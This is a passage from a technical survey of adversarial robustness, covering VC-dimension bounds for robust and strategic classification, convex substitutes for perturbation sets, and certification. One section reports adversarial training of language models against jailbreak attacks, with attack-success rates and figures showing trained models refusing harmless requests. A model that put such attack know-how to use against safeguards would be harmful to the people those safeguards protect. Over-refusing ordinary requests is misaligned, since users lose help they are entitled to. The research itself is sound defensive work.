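For example, suppose the adversary can darken each of two pixels by up to 0.1 but cannot brighten them. For w = (1, 1), the adversary can reduce the margin of a "yes" example by up to 0.2 but cannot reduce the margin of a "no" example. The errors are the same as if the threshold were 0.1 higher and the adversary could reduce either kind of margin by up to 0.1.

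So for halfspaces, any compact set of displacements gives the dimension d + 1, provided that all examples share it.

### Discs without uniform convergence

For other classes, even a shared round set may not be enough for uniform convergence. The background section described how, for any finite number of inputs, there is a class of VC dimension 1 whose robust losses realize every pattern on those inputs. A single class can do this for every finite number.

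Let the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, … be the points (3, 0), (6, 0), (9, 0) and so on, all labelled "yes", and let each perturbation set be the disc of radius 1 around its input. The discs do not overlap. For every finite set S of positive integers, define a classifier h_S that outputs "no" at one point in the disc around xᵢ for each i in S, and "yes" everywhere else. To give each classifier its own "no" points, let k be the sum of 2^(i−1) over all i in S, so that S = {1, 3} gets k = 1 + 4 = 5. The "no" points of h_S lie at a distance 1/(k + 1) to the right of the centres. For S = {1, 3}, these are (3⅙, 0) and (9⅙, 0).

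The robust loss of h_S at xᵢ is 1 if i is in S and 0 otherwise. The robust losses therefore realize every pattern on any finite number of inputs, so their VC dimension is infinite. The classifiers have VC dimension 1, because no two of them output "no" at the same point.

Now suppose the data are drawn uniformly from the first 2n inputs. For every sample of n examples, the class contains a classifier that has "no" points in the disc of every input missing from the sample and in no other disc. Its robust loss is 0 on the sample and at least ½ in the population. This is true for every n, so no amount of data gives uniform convergence, although a suitable improper learner still succeeds.

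When people can change their features to get a "yes" from a classifier, round perturbation sets flatten some parts of its effective boundary and sharpen others. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) showed this in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, having started from the conjecture that round sets would simplify the classifier by smoothing its boundary. If people can move a distance α, a round "yes" region of radius r effectively grows to radius r + α, which makes its boundary flatter. But a round "no" region shrinks, so its boundary curves more sharply, and it disappears if its radius is less than α.

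In the example with discs, the inputs where h_S is not robust form a union of discs of radius 1 around its "no" points. Each disc is simple, but the union can contain any number of them in infinitely many arrangements. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) therefore puts a condition on such regions directly. It shows that a proper learner exists if both the class and its margin regions have finite VC dimension, where a margin region is the set of inputs whose perturbations can change the classifier's answer. Halfspaces with ℓp balls meet this condition.

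Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, show that uniform convergence can fail even on a line, where the perturbation sets are intervals. They construct a single class of VC dimension 1 whose dimension becomes infinite at every radius greater than 0. A simpler version, for n inputs and a radius of ⅓, assigns each subset S of {1, …, n} a decimal with a 1 in each position in S and 0 elsewhere. For example, the subset {1, 3} gets 0.101, and its classifier outputs "yes" only at 1.101 and 3.101.

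These constructions also disprove Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's conjecture that there is a limit on how much strategic behaviour can increase the VC dimension, since no limit holds for all classes. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld point out that the dimension can also fall from infinity to 0. Suppose people on a line can move by up to ½, and the class contains every classifier that labels all the integers "yes". The labels elsewhere are arbitrary, so the class has infinite VC dimension. But everyone can reach an integer, so after people move, every classifier labels everyone "yes".

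Cullina and colleagues give an example with a less contrived class. Each classifier answers "yes" at a single point with integer coordinates and "no" everywhere else, so its VC dimension is 1. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1, which makes the perturbation sets cubes, or squares in the plane. Take the "no" examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1):

| The only "yes" point | Wrong on (−1, 1)? | Wrong on (1, −1)? |
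|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

In d dimensions, the same construction uses d examples and the 2ᵈ corners of a cube, so the robust losses have VC dimension at least d. The classifiers are shifted copies of one another and the perturbation sets overlap, so a large gap between the two VC dimensions does not require separate discs or elaborate codes.

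All these examples rely on errors at isolated points, which a random perturbation would almost never hit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a class whose robust losses have a VC dimension above any chosen m, but their dimension falls to 1 if the loss ignores a large enough fraction of the perturbations.

### A different norm for each example

Halfspaces have no isolated errors, but they too can lose uniform convergence if the perturbation sets do not share a shape. Sundaram and colleagues prove this in a setting that includes both adversarial and strategic classification. Each data point has a preference r, which is positive if it prefers the answer "yes" and negative if it prefers "no". It moves to the point z that maximizes its gain,

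r·1[h(z) = "yes"] − c(z, x).

The strategic VC dimension is the largest number of data points, each with its own preference, on which the class can produce every pattern of answers after the points move. If every preference is either r or −r, it equals the adversarial VC dimension with budget r, because an adversary always wants the wrong answer.

For halfspaces and an instance-invariant cost given by a norm, Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic VC dimension is d + 1 for any bounded preferences. The strength of a preference acts as a budget, so the perturbation sets may differ in size. In adversarial terms, the sets have the form x + ρ(x)B, where ρ is any nonnegative function. The earlier proof still works if we choose the sign of u so that u₁ρ(x₁) + … + uₙρ(xₙ) is at least 0. Halfspaces in the plane therefore have dimension 3 even if every example has a disc of a different radius.

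This freedom is special to halfspaces. Sundaram and colleagues also construct a class for which any single budget gives dimension 1, but n different budgets give dimension n. The class has inputs 1, …, n and a destination for each subset of {1, …, n}. Input i can reach a subset at cost i if the subset contains i, and at cost i + 1 if it does not. With a budget of i, it can therefore reach exactly the subsets that contain i. If each input i has budget i and a classifier outputs "yes" at only one subset, the inputs that can reach a "yes" are exactly the members of that subset.

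Separable costs, which have the form max{c₂(z) − c₁(x), 0}, are at the other extreme. Every perturbation set is a sublevel set of the same function c₂, so of any two sets, one contains the other. If two people want the same answer, the one with the larger set can get it whenever the other can, which rules out one of the four patterns. Among any three people with a preference, two want the same answer, so the strategic VC dimension is at most 2. This bound holds for every class of classifiers, whatever the shape of c₂'s sublevel sets.

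*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* gives another case where a non-convex set causes no difficulty. It studies the errors that occur when someone a linear classifier would reject can move to get accepted. With norm balls, the VC dimension of these errors is at most 2d + 2. If people can instead change any one feature without limit, the perturbation set is a non-convex cross, and the dimension is d + 1. Everyone can then move past every boundary, so the errors depend only on whom the classifier would reject before anyone moves.

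By contrast, Sundaram and colleagues show that when each example has its own norm, halfspaces have infinite dimension even in the plane. The perturbation sets are all convex polygons, symmetric around their inputs.

Two inputs, both labeled "no" and very close to the origin, are enough to show how the proof works. Each set of errors gets a direction: 0 degrees for no errors, 45 degrees for an error on the first input only, 90 degrees for the second only, and 135 degrees for both. The first input can move a distance of 1 at 45 and 135 degrees and in the two opposite directions. Its perturbation set is the convex hull of the four points it reaches this way, which is a square. The second input can move a distance of 1 at 90 and 135 degrees and in the opposite directions, so its set is a parallelogram.

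Each direction defines a halfspace classifier that labels a point positive if it lies more than 0.85 from the origin in that direction. The table shows how far each perturbation set extends.

| Direction of the halfspace | Reach of the first set | Reach of the second set | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 0.71 | none |
| 45° | 1 | 0.71 | first input |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1 | second input |
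| 135° | 1 | 1 | both inputs |

With n inputs, the construction uses 2ⁿ directions, one for each set of errors. The proof places all the inputs at the origin, but a cost that depends on x would give them all the same norm there. We can fix this by moving the inputs slightly apart, as in the two-input example, because every reach is strictly above or below the threshold. Placing a cluster of n inputs for each n, each in its own part of the plane, gives a single cost function with infinite dimension.

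The polygons can also be almost round. If the directions are ordered so that each set of errors is followed by its complement, every polygon has a corner in at least one of any three consecutive directions. For ten inputs, there are 1,024 directions about 0.18 degrees apart, and every polygon contains a disc of radius 0.99998 and lies inside a disc of radius 1. Halfspaces can realize every pattern on all ten inputs with these polygons, whereas they could do so on at most three if all ten sets were exactly discs.

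The halfspaces here succeed or fail by tiny margins, but the 0-1 loss does not depend on the size of the margin. Tolerant learning avoids this problem if the boundaries stay within a bounded region.

Neither efficient training nor uniform convergence guarantees the other. Sundaram and colleagues show that when each example has its own norm and a preference for the wrong label, convex optimization finds a perfectly robust halfspace for the sample in polynomial time, if one exists. Uniform convergence can still fail in this setting. When all examples share one Euclidean cost and preferences are arbitrary, uniform convergence holds, but minimizing the loss on the sample is NP-hard.

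### Ellipsoids and other simple shapes

A shared shape is not the only way to avoid infinite dimension. Suppose each perturbation set is an ellipsoid,

U(x) = {x + A_x v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1},

where the matrix A_x can depend on x in any way. The ellipsoids can then point in different directions and have different proportions. The support function of the displacements is ‖A_xᵀw‖, so a halfspace is right on the whole ellipsoid exactly when

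y(w·x − b) > ‖A_xᵀw‖.

This is equivalent to two conditions without a square root:

y(w·x − b) > 0 and (w·x − b)² − ‖A_xᵀw‖² > 0.

For a fixed example, both left-hand sides are polynomials in the d + 1 parameters w and b, one of degree 1 and the other of degree at most 2. The matrix A_x affects only their coefficients.

A theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum covers classes of this kind. As *Learning Complexity Dimensions for a Continuous-Time Control System* states it, if a class has ℓ real parameters and each answer depends on the signs of at most s polynomials of degree at most q in those parameters, then the VC dimension is at most

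2ℓ·log₂(8eqs),

where e is about 2.718. With ℓ = d + 1, q = 2 and s = 2, this is about 12.9(d + 1). In the plane, the adversarial VC dimension is therefore at most 38, however the ellipses vary.

The theorem holds because a few low-degree polynomials cannot produce many combinations of signs. *Clifford Circuits can be Properly PAC Learned if and only if RP=NP* (2022) gives the steps for a more general version. With m examples there are ms polynomials, which have at most (8eqms/ℓ)^ℓ combinations of signs. Realizing every pattern requires at least 2ᵐ combinations, which exceeds that limit once m is large enough. For ellipses in the plane, the condition is approximately 2ᵐ ≤ (29m)³, which fails once m reaches 30. Solving the inequality directly lowers the bound from 38 to 29.

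The same theorem applies to polygons with at most k corners. A halfspace is right on a polygon exactly when it is right at every corner, so each polygon gives at most k linear conditions. The bound is 2(d + 1)·log₂(8ek). For quadrilaterals in the plane it is again 38, and it does not change if the perturbation set contains only the four corners.

The polygons of Sundaram and colleagues have 2ⁿ corners for n inputs, so the number of corners must grow without limit for the dimension to become infinite. The bound must also grow with log k, because polygons with k corners can give a dimension of at least log₂ k.

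For halfspaces, uniform convergence depends on whether the perturbation sets share a shape or have shapes of limited complexity. Convexity is not necessary, because a shared four-pointed star gives the same dimension as a disc, and it is not sufficient, because almost round convex polygons can make the dimension infinite.

### Neural networks

A simple calculation with support functions doesn't work for neural networks, because one perturbation affects many units at once. Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, tried to extend the halfspace theorem to networks whose units output one of two values. Each unit in the first layer is a halfspace, so an ℓp attack doesn't change its VC dimension. They multiply together the number of patterns each unit can produce and conclude that the adversarial VC dimension of a network with E connections is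 of order E log E, the same order as the ordinary bound. For 1,000 connections, their formula gives about 24,000.

However, the proof treats the units separately. Suppose the input is a number t, and one unit fires when t > 0.5 and another when t < −0.5. The network outputs "yes" only if both fire, which never happens. An adversary who can move t = 0 by up to 1 can switch on either unit, but not both. Now suppose the second unit fires when t > 0.6 instead. The adversary can still switch each unit on or off, but moving to t = 1 switches on both, and the network outputs "yes". The proof does not distinguish these cases because it considers only whether each unit can be switched, although the first network is robust at 0 and the second is not. The bound may still be true, but this argument does not establish it.

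Filmus and colleagues avoid this problem with a more general approach. They consider classifiers and perturbation sets that a fixed formula with real parameters can describe. The formula may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and phrases such as "there is a z such that". A network has a robust error when there is a z in U(x) that it labels wrongly, so the same kind of formula that describes the network and the perturbation set also describes the robust loss.

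Some formulas can be rewritten without z. For example, a threshold classifier on a line outputs "yes" when z > a, and the condition "there is a z within ε of x such that z > a" is equivalent to x + ε > a. A theorem of Tarski guarantees that z can always be eliminated from formulas built from polynomials, although this may produce many more polynomials of higher degree. Bounds like Goldberg and Jerrum's then apply. Formulas with exponentials, which describe networks with sigmoid units, require other tools.

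The theorem shows that the VC dimension stays finite for networks with common activation functions and a fixed architecture. It covers ℓp distances and several measures of difference between probability distributions. The perturbation sets need not be convex, so four-pointed stars and limits on the number of changed pixels both qualify. The sets may also vary with x if the same formula describes the variation. The classifiers also have to fit a fixed formula, and the discs with hidden "no" points show that a simple perturbation set alone is not enough.

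The general theorem guarantees uniform convergence but gives no explicit constants, so we can't use it to calculate how many examples are enough. Filmus and colleagues obtain explicit bounds, which depend on the number of parameters and the complexity of the formulas, when the only quantifier in the formulas is "there is". Alternatively, covering-number bounds for the robust loss allow perturbation sets of any shape, but they can be very large for deep networks.

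A narrower assumption about the attack can lead to more specific bounds. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) studies signal-reconstruction networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimization algorithm. It assumes that the attacker uses the fast-gradient method and that the perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε. Under these assumptions, it bounds the gap between training and population error for all networks of this kind at once, with high probability. The proof shows that the attacked network's output changes only gradually with its weights. Since the fast-gradient method takes a single step, the result does not bound the error under the worst perturbation of length at most ε.

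Even a finite VC dimension may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that robust classification can require networks whose size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, whose perturbation sets are convex balls. If networks with at most M parameters could robustly solve every task in a certain family, a single architecture with on the order of M³ parameters could imitate all of them. To solve so many different tasks, that architecture would need a VC dimension that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Since the VC dimension of a network grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters, M must also grow exponentially.

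## Second dispute: what does a convex substitute cost?

Replacing a perturbation set with its convex hull does not change the robust loss of a halfspace, but a neural network can classify every perturbation in a set correctly and still misclassify the average of two of them. Training on the hull then penalizes the network for errors on perturbations that no attacker can produce, but it also gives gradient ascent a set without gaps to search. Whether the substitution is worthwhile depends on which perturbations the hull adds and how the network behaves on them.

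### How much the hull adds

Suppose the adversary may change at most k of an image's d coordinates, each by at most 1. The hull of this set consists of all displacements δ with

‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1 and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ k,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change and ‖δ‖₁ is the total change. Every sparse displacement meets both conditions, and the conditions define a convex set, so the hull is no larger than this.

To see that it is no smaller, consider the corners of the set, the points that are not midway between two other points in it. A corner cannot have two coordinates with sizes strictly between 0 and 1, because one size could grow while the other shrank, or the reverse, without changing the total of the sizes. If exactly one coordinate had such a size, the total would not be a whole number, so it would be below k and that coordinate could move either way. If every size is 0 or 1 and the total is below k, a zero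 coordinate can move either way. So each corner has exactly k coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0, which makes it a sparse displacement, and every point of the set is a weighted average of corners.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. With k = 24, these can be divided into 128 groups of 24, and an attack can raise any one group by 1. The average of these 128 attacks raises every coordinate by 1/128, or about 2/255. The hull contains every dense change of this size, whatever its signs, although the original set contains none of them. The hull contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 only if k is at least 97. These figures assume that each coordinate can move by 1 in either direction. In a mid-grey image each can move by only ½, so the dense changes in the hull are half as large.

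Small dense changes can lower a classifier's score more than large sparse ones. A classifier can withstand sparse attacks by capping the effect of each coordinate. Suppose a change of δᵢ in coordinate i lowers the score by the smaller of |δᵢ| and 1/128, and the score starts 1 above the threshold. Changing 24 coordinates lowers the score by at most 24/128, or about 0.19, so the classifier is robust on the true set. But the hull also contains the change of 1/128 in all 3,072 coordinates, which lowers the score by 24. Training on the hull would therefore rule out this classifier, even though its cap is a good defence against the actual threat.

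### Synonyms and word vectors

Text classifiers represent each word by a vector, so a word's synonyms become a finite set of points. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaces this set with its convex hull. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, a review has on average 6¹⁰⁸ combinations of substitutes, the number that 108 words with six options each would give. A search over the hulls adjusts only one weight per option, about 650 in all. Each word's vector is a weighted average of its options' vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Writing the weights as exponentials divided by their sum enforces both conditions, so gradient ascent needs no projection.

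Dong and colleagues compared the hull with two other convex sets, a ball around each word vector and the smallest box that contains all the substitutes. A ball can leave out some synonyms, while a box includes them all but can add far more other points than the hull does. For two synonyms at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the hull is a diagonal segment and the box is a square. Another method trained on real substitute words, chosen by using the gradient to estimate the effect of each swap. The table gives results for an LSTM, a network that processes words in order.

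| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews (%) | Under a genetic attack (%) | Under a greedy attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Real words chosen by gradient | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Hull, with a penalty on blends | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

Training on the hull did better under attack than training on real words, but scored 0.7 points lower on unaltered reviews. The gradient estimate often misses the worst combination of words, so this result does not show that the hull is a better target than the true set.

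The last row also departs from the plain hull, because Dong and colleagues penalize the entropy of the weights, −Σ w log w, which is 0 for a single real word and about 1.8 for an even blend of six. With a convolutional network on the same reviews, adding the penalty raised accuracy under the greedy attack from 61.6 to 75.7 percent and accuracy on unaltered reviews from 80.6 to 82.2 percent, so the blends in the middle of the hull seem to hurt accuracy. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same comparison with a simpler model gave gains of only 1.4 and 1.1 points. On the film reviews, a stronger penalty improved accuracy under the greedy attack further but lowered it under the genetic attack. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to a search that stays too close to single words to find strong perturbations.

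### Embedding perturbations for language models

Large language models also first turn text into vectors, called embeddings. In continuous adversarial training, the trainer adds small vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request, choosing them by gradient ascent to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, but finding them takes much less computation than searching through text. *MixAT* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 7 billion parameters at about $20 with this method and $192 with an earlier method that searches for adversarial text.

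Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why this protects against changes to the text. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from N examples in its prompt. If the attacker moves M of the examples by up to ρ, and training used perturbations of up to ε in the embedding space, the main term in their bound on the robust risk is proportional to

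(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. For given singular values, a larger ε gives a smaller bound. But the attacker's changes also fill a ball here, because the inputs are vectors, not words. The theorem therefore relates one convex set to another and does not cover what is lost when a ball replaces a finite vocabulary.

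Their experiments show that the defence can make a model's answers much worse. For Mistral-7B, continuous training cut the success rate of one automated attack from 75 to 7 percent, but the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model fell from 91 to 16 percent. A penalty that evens out the singular values raised this share to only 29 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell much less, from 91 to 77 percent.

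A ball around the original request also misses attacks that rephrase it. *MixAT* compares several training sets for Zephyr-7B. The table shows how often at least one of several attacks succeeded and how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Perturbations used in training | At least one attack succeeded (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
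| Embedding ball around the request | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Paraphrases | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Either the ball or a paraphrase | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Ball around each paraphrase | 15.0 | 74.0 |

The test used 40 harmful requests, so the gap between the last two rows in the first column is three requests. The sets in these rows are generally non-convex, and training on either protects far better than training on the ball alone. But *MixAT* did not train on the hull of the paraphrases, so the comparison shows that the ball was in the wrong place or too small, not that its convexity caused the weaker protection.

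Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report a similar result for Llama 3 8B. At least one attack succeeded on 88 percent of harmful requests after training with embedding perturbations alone or only on varied prompts sampled from another language model, but on 36 percent after training with both. Hu and colleagues limited the number of gradient steps but not the size of the perturbations, so the formal perturbation set was the whole embedding space, which contains every text of the same length. A larger convex set could not have helped, because those texts were already in the set and the search did not reach them.

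Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) make the closest comparison between convex and discrete training in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. An attack succeeds if swapping tokens (words or parts of words) makes a rejected answer outscore the preferred one.

| Training | Successful attacks (%) | Average edits needed | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
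|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 95.3 | 94 | 63.3 |
| Embedding ball | 92.7 | 123 | 63.3 |
| Token swaps | 68.3 | 258 | 63.2 |

An attack that failed after 512 edits counts as 512 in the average. Training on real swaps gave much more protection with almost no loss of accuracy. But this attack chooses its swaps with gradients, as the third model's training did. Most of the advantage disappeared when a separate language model proposed the swaps, with attacks succeeding 99.3, 98.0 and 97.0 percent of the time against the three models. The two kinds of training also used different loss functions, and an embedding ball is not the hull of the possible swaps. For models that retrieve documents, training on the ball improved ordinary search quality more than training on swaps did, so the ball may be useful even where it gives little robustness.

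Other recent work changes different parts of the training problem. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embedding perturbations but gives more weight to the examples on which those perturbations do the most damage. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model can pass ordinary tests by always opening with a refusal, without learning to recover once it has begun an unsafe answer. Changing the perturbation set for the prompt does not directly address that weakness.

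### The hull of two norm balls

Sometimes the defender wants to cover the extra inputs in a hull anyway. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, consider an adversary who can choose perturbations from either an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ or an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, neither of which contains the other. The union of the two balls is not convex, and they ask how large a Euclidean ball fits inside the union and inside its convex hull.

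The nearest point outside the union has one coordinate at ε∞ and the rest of the ℓ1 budget spread evenly over the others. Its distance from the centre is

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

For CIFAR-10 images with the common choices ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the largest centered Euclidean ball inside the union of the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ balls has radius about 0.22. Robustness on the union therefore does not guarantee robustness on the usual Euclidean ball of radius 0.5.

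The hull contains a much larger ball. Its support function in a direction w is the larger of ε₁‖w‖∞ and ε∞‖w‖₁, the support functions of the two balls. The larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, and ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ is at least ‖w‖₂², so

max{ε₁‖w‖∞, ε∞‖w‖₁} ≥ √(ε₁ε∞ · ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞) ≥ √(ε₁ε∞) · ‖w‖₂.

The right-hand side is the support function of a Euclidean ball of radius √(ε₁ε∞), so the hull contains that ball. Here the radius is 0.61, and it does not shrink as the dimension grows. A halfspace that is robust on both original balls is therefore also robust on the Euclidean ball of radius 0.5.

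A ReLU network that is robust on the two balls may not be robust on their convex hull, because it can fail in a small region of the hull outside both balls. A ReLU network is affine (linear apart from a constant) on each of many polytopes. If one of these polytopes contains both balls, it also contains their hull, since polytopes are convex, and the argument for halfspaces applies there. Croce and Hein's certificate therefore uses distances to the polytope's boundary as well as to the decision boundary. During training, they add a penalty that pushes both boundaries away from the data in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The resulting networks were the first with non-trivial provable robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at once.

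Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, conjecture that the halfspace argument holds approximately for networks without this condition. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network trained on the ℓ∞ ball for three more epochs, either on all three balls or only on the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls.

| Training | ℓ∞ accuracy (%) | ℓ2 accuracy (%) | ℓ1 accuracy (%) | All three (%) | Seconds per epoch |
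|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| All three balls | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

Leaving out the ℓ2 ball did not reduce ℓ2 accuracy, as the conjecture predicts. If training on a non-convex union already gives robustness on much of its hull, then training on the hull should reduce accuracy only slightly. But the starting network already had 59.8 percent ℓ2 accuracy after training on the ℓ∞ ball alone, so some of this robustness did not come from training on the union. The experiment also tested only one ball inside the hull, not the whole hull.

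### A ball in latent space

A generative model offers a way to keep a non-convex set while searching a convex one. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on examples of original and perturbed inputs. One network compresses each pair into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the other reconstructs the perturbed input from this vector and the original. A further network predicts, from the original x alone, the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of the latent vectors. If g is the reconstruction, the perturbation set is

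U(x) = {g(μ(x) + σ(x)u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε},

where σ(x) multiplies u coordinate by coordinate.

The vectors u form a ball, so projecting onto it only requires shortening vectors that are too long. The set of reconstructed images is usually not convex, because g is not linear. If two latent vectors produce an image rotated left and the same image rotated right, the vector midway between them may produce the upright image. Averaging the two images pixel by pixel would instead show both rotated copies overlaid.

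The method still cannot represent every set. A ball is connected and g is continuous, so the set of reconstructed images is connected too. If a sticker can be on one corner of a sign or on another but nowhere else, any latent ball that covers both possibilities also produces images in between. These might show the sticker partway along the edge or a faint sticker on each corner, depending on what g has learned. The reconstruction can also leave out real perturbations, whereas a convex hull contains all of them. Even when the set of latent vectors is simple, searching it can be hard, as Engstrom and colleagues found with rotations and shifts.

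### Convex outer bounds on a network

Certification uses convex substitutes for a different purpose, to prove that a network is robust. Even if the perturbation set is convex, the set of outputs it produces in a network's hidden layers usually is not. For example, as t runs from −1 to 1, the pair (max(0, t), max(0, −t)) traces an L shape. A verifier can enclose the possible outputs in a convex set and check that the network's prediction is correct for every point in it. This check can fail for a robust network, but it never certifies a vulnerable one.

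The final score is linear in the last hidden layer's outputs, so replacing the exact set of those outputs with its convex hull would not change the minimum score. But minimizing the score over that hull is equivalent to finding the worst input, which Sinha and colleagues showed to be NP-hard for ReLU networks and box perturbation sets. Verifiers therefore enclose each unit separately, and they lose precision by doing so.

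Take inputs s and t between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, s + t) and max(0, s − t). Their sum is never more than 2. Three ways of bounding it give different answers:

- **Intervals.** Each unit lies between 0 and 2, so the sum is at most 4.
- **Triangles.** For an input a between −2 and 2, the graph of max(0, a) has a triangle as its hull, with the line (a + 2)/2 as its upper edge. Adding the upper edges for the two units gives s + 2, which is at most 3.
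- **Case splitting.** Considering separately whether each unit is on or off gives four cases, and the largest value in any of them is 2.

If the network's score is 2.5 minus this sum, it is always at least 0.5, but neither intervals nor triangles can prove that it stays positive. Splitting can, but n undecided units may produce 2ⁿ cases. Branch and bound, which *FocusBranch* applies to few-pixel attacks, is designed to avoid examining most of them.

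The loss of precision also affects training. The box method in the table of word substitutions propagates bounds through the network, and Dong and colleagues note that the unnecessary space can grow with the network's depth. The LSTM trained this way classified 76.8 percent of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 82.5 percent for the one trained on hulls. The gap was smaller for the convolutional network, at 81.0 and 81.7 percent. The box method differs in both its perturbation set and how it bounds the worst case, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of either. Croce and Hein wrote in 2021 that provable defences were still restricted to rather simple convolutional networks.

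### Is the loss convex near the data?

Replacing a perturbation set with its convex hull does not change the worst-case loss if the loss is convex in the input over the hull. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that such convexity emerges near the data within a few epochs of training.

Their argument splits the curvature of the loss into two parts. For the usual cross-entropy loss and a network with label scores f₁, …, f_C, it is

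∇²ℓ = JᵀAJ + Σⱼ eⱼ∇²fⱼ,

where J contains the gradients of the scores, A is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and eⱼ is the predicted probability of label j minus the correct value of 0 or 1. The first part never curves downward. The second can, but it shrinks as training reduces the errors eⱼ. As evidence, Mehouachi and Jabari plot the loss around CIFAR-10 training images after one epoch and after ten. The plots follow the two directions of most extreme curvature at each image, and the later ones look convex.

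For ReLU networks, part of this claim holds exactly. Within one of the polytopes where the network is affine, the second part is zero and the cross-entropy loss is convex. The loss can be non-convex only where the hull crosses from one polytope to another. Replacing a small enough perturbation set by its hull therefore leaves the worst-case loss unchanged at almost every input, but this does not determine how small the set has to be.

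There are two reasons to doubt that the result extends to realistic attacks. First, with ten labels, A has rank at most 9, so the first part adds no curvature in at least 3,063 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions. In those directions, even a small second part can make the loss curve downward. Second, the errors are small only where the network is confident and correct, so the argument is weakest at the inputs an adversary would choose. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.99, no error exceeds 0.01, but if a perturbation cuts that probability to 0.3, one error is 0.7.

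The plots show individual images and do not measure how often convexity holds across a data set or out to what radius. The success of the paper's training method does not settle this either, because the method takes a single gradient step, which Mehouachi and Jabari note gives the same result whether the loss is locally linear or convex.

Distance also matters. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is 1.7 from the original image in Euclidean distance, while changing 24 coordinates by 1 moves it by 4.9. The experiments with synonyms are also evidence against convexity over larger sets. If the loss were convex over the hull of a word's substitutes, no blend could have a higher loss than every real word, and an exact search would not need the entropy penalty. Yet without the penalty, the search settled on blends, and training on them gave worse results. The search took only ten steps, so it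 may have stopped before reaching a real word, but these results don't support the idea that using the plain hull does no harm at that scale.

Convexity would make the replacement harmless, but the worst case could still be hard to find, because maximizing a convex function over a box can be intractable.

### The comparison that would settle it

To measure how much a hull worsens performance, one would train the same network twice, once on the true perturbation set and once on its hull, and compare the two on unaltered inputs and on the true set. Each of the experiments above also changes something else. Dong and colleagues compare hulls with and without a penalty, but their only training on real words uses an approximate search. Tamber and colleagues train on real swaps, but compare them with a ball and use a different loss. In Zhong and Liu's tests on few-pixel attacks, the models differ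 in size and training data.

A fair test needs a set small enough to search exhaustively. On a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, a black sticker of 5 × 5 pixels has 576 possible positions. A computer can try them all, so a weak attack cannot distort the result. The convex hull is still much larger than the set. It contains the average of the 576 images, which has no visible sticker but is about 4 percent darker over most of its area. For text, five words with six options each give 7,776 versions of a sentence, also few enough to check.

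If the network trained on the hull did as well on both measures, using the convex substitute would not have hurt performance for that set. If it did worse, the difference would be due to convexity alone, since both networks would have been trained against the true worst case or something stronger. This requires a reliable search of the hull too, which one could check with many restarts or, for small networks, with exact verification. Testing the network trained on the true set against the hull would show whether it had become robust there without being trained to, as Croce and Hein's conjecture suggests.

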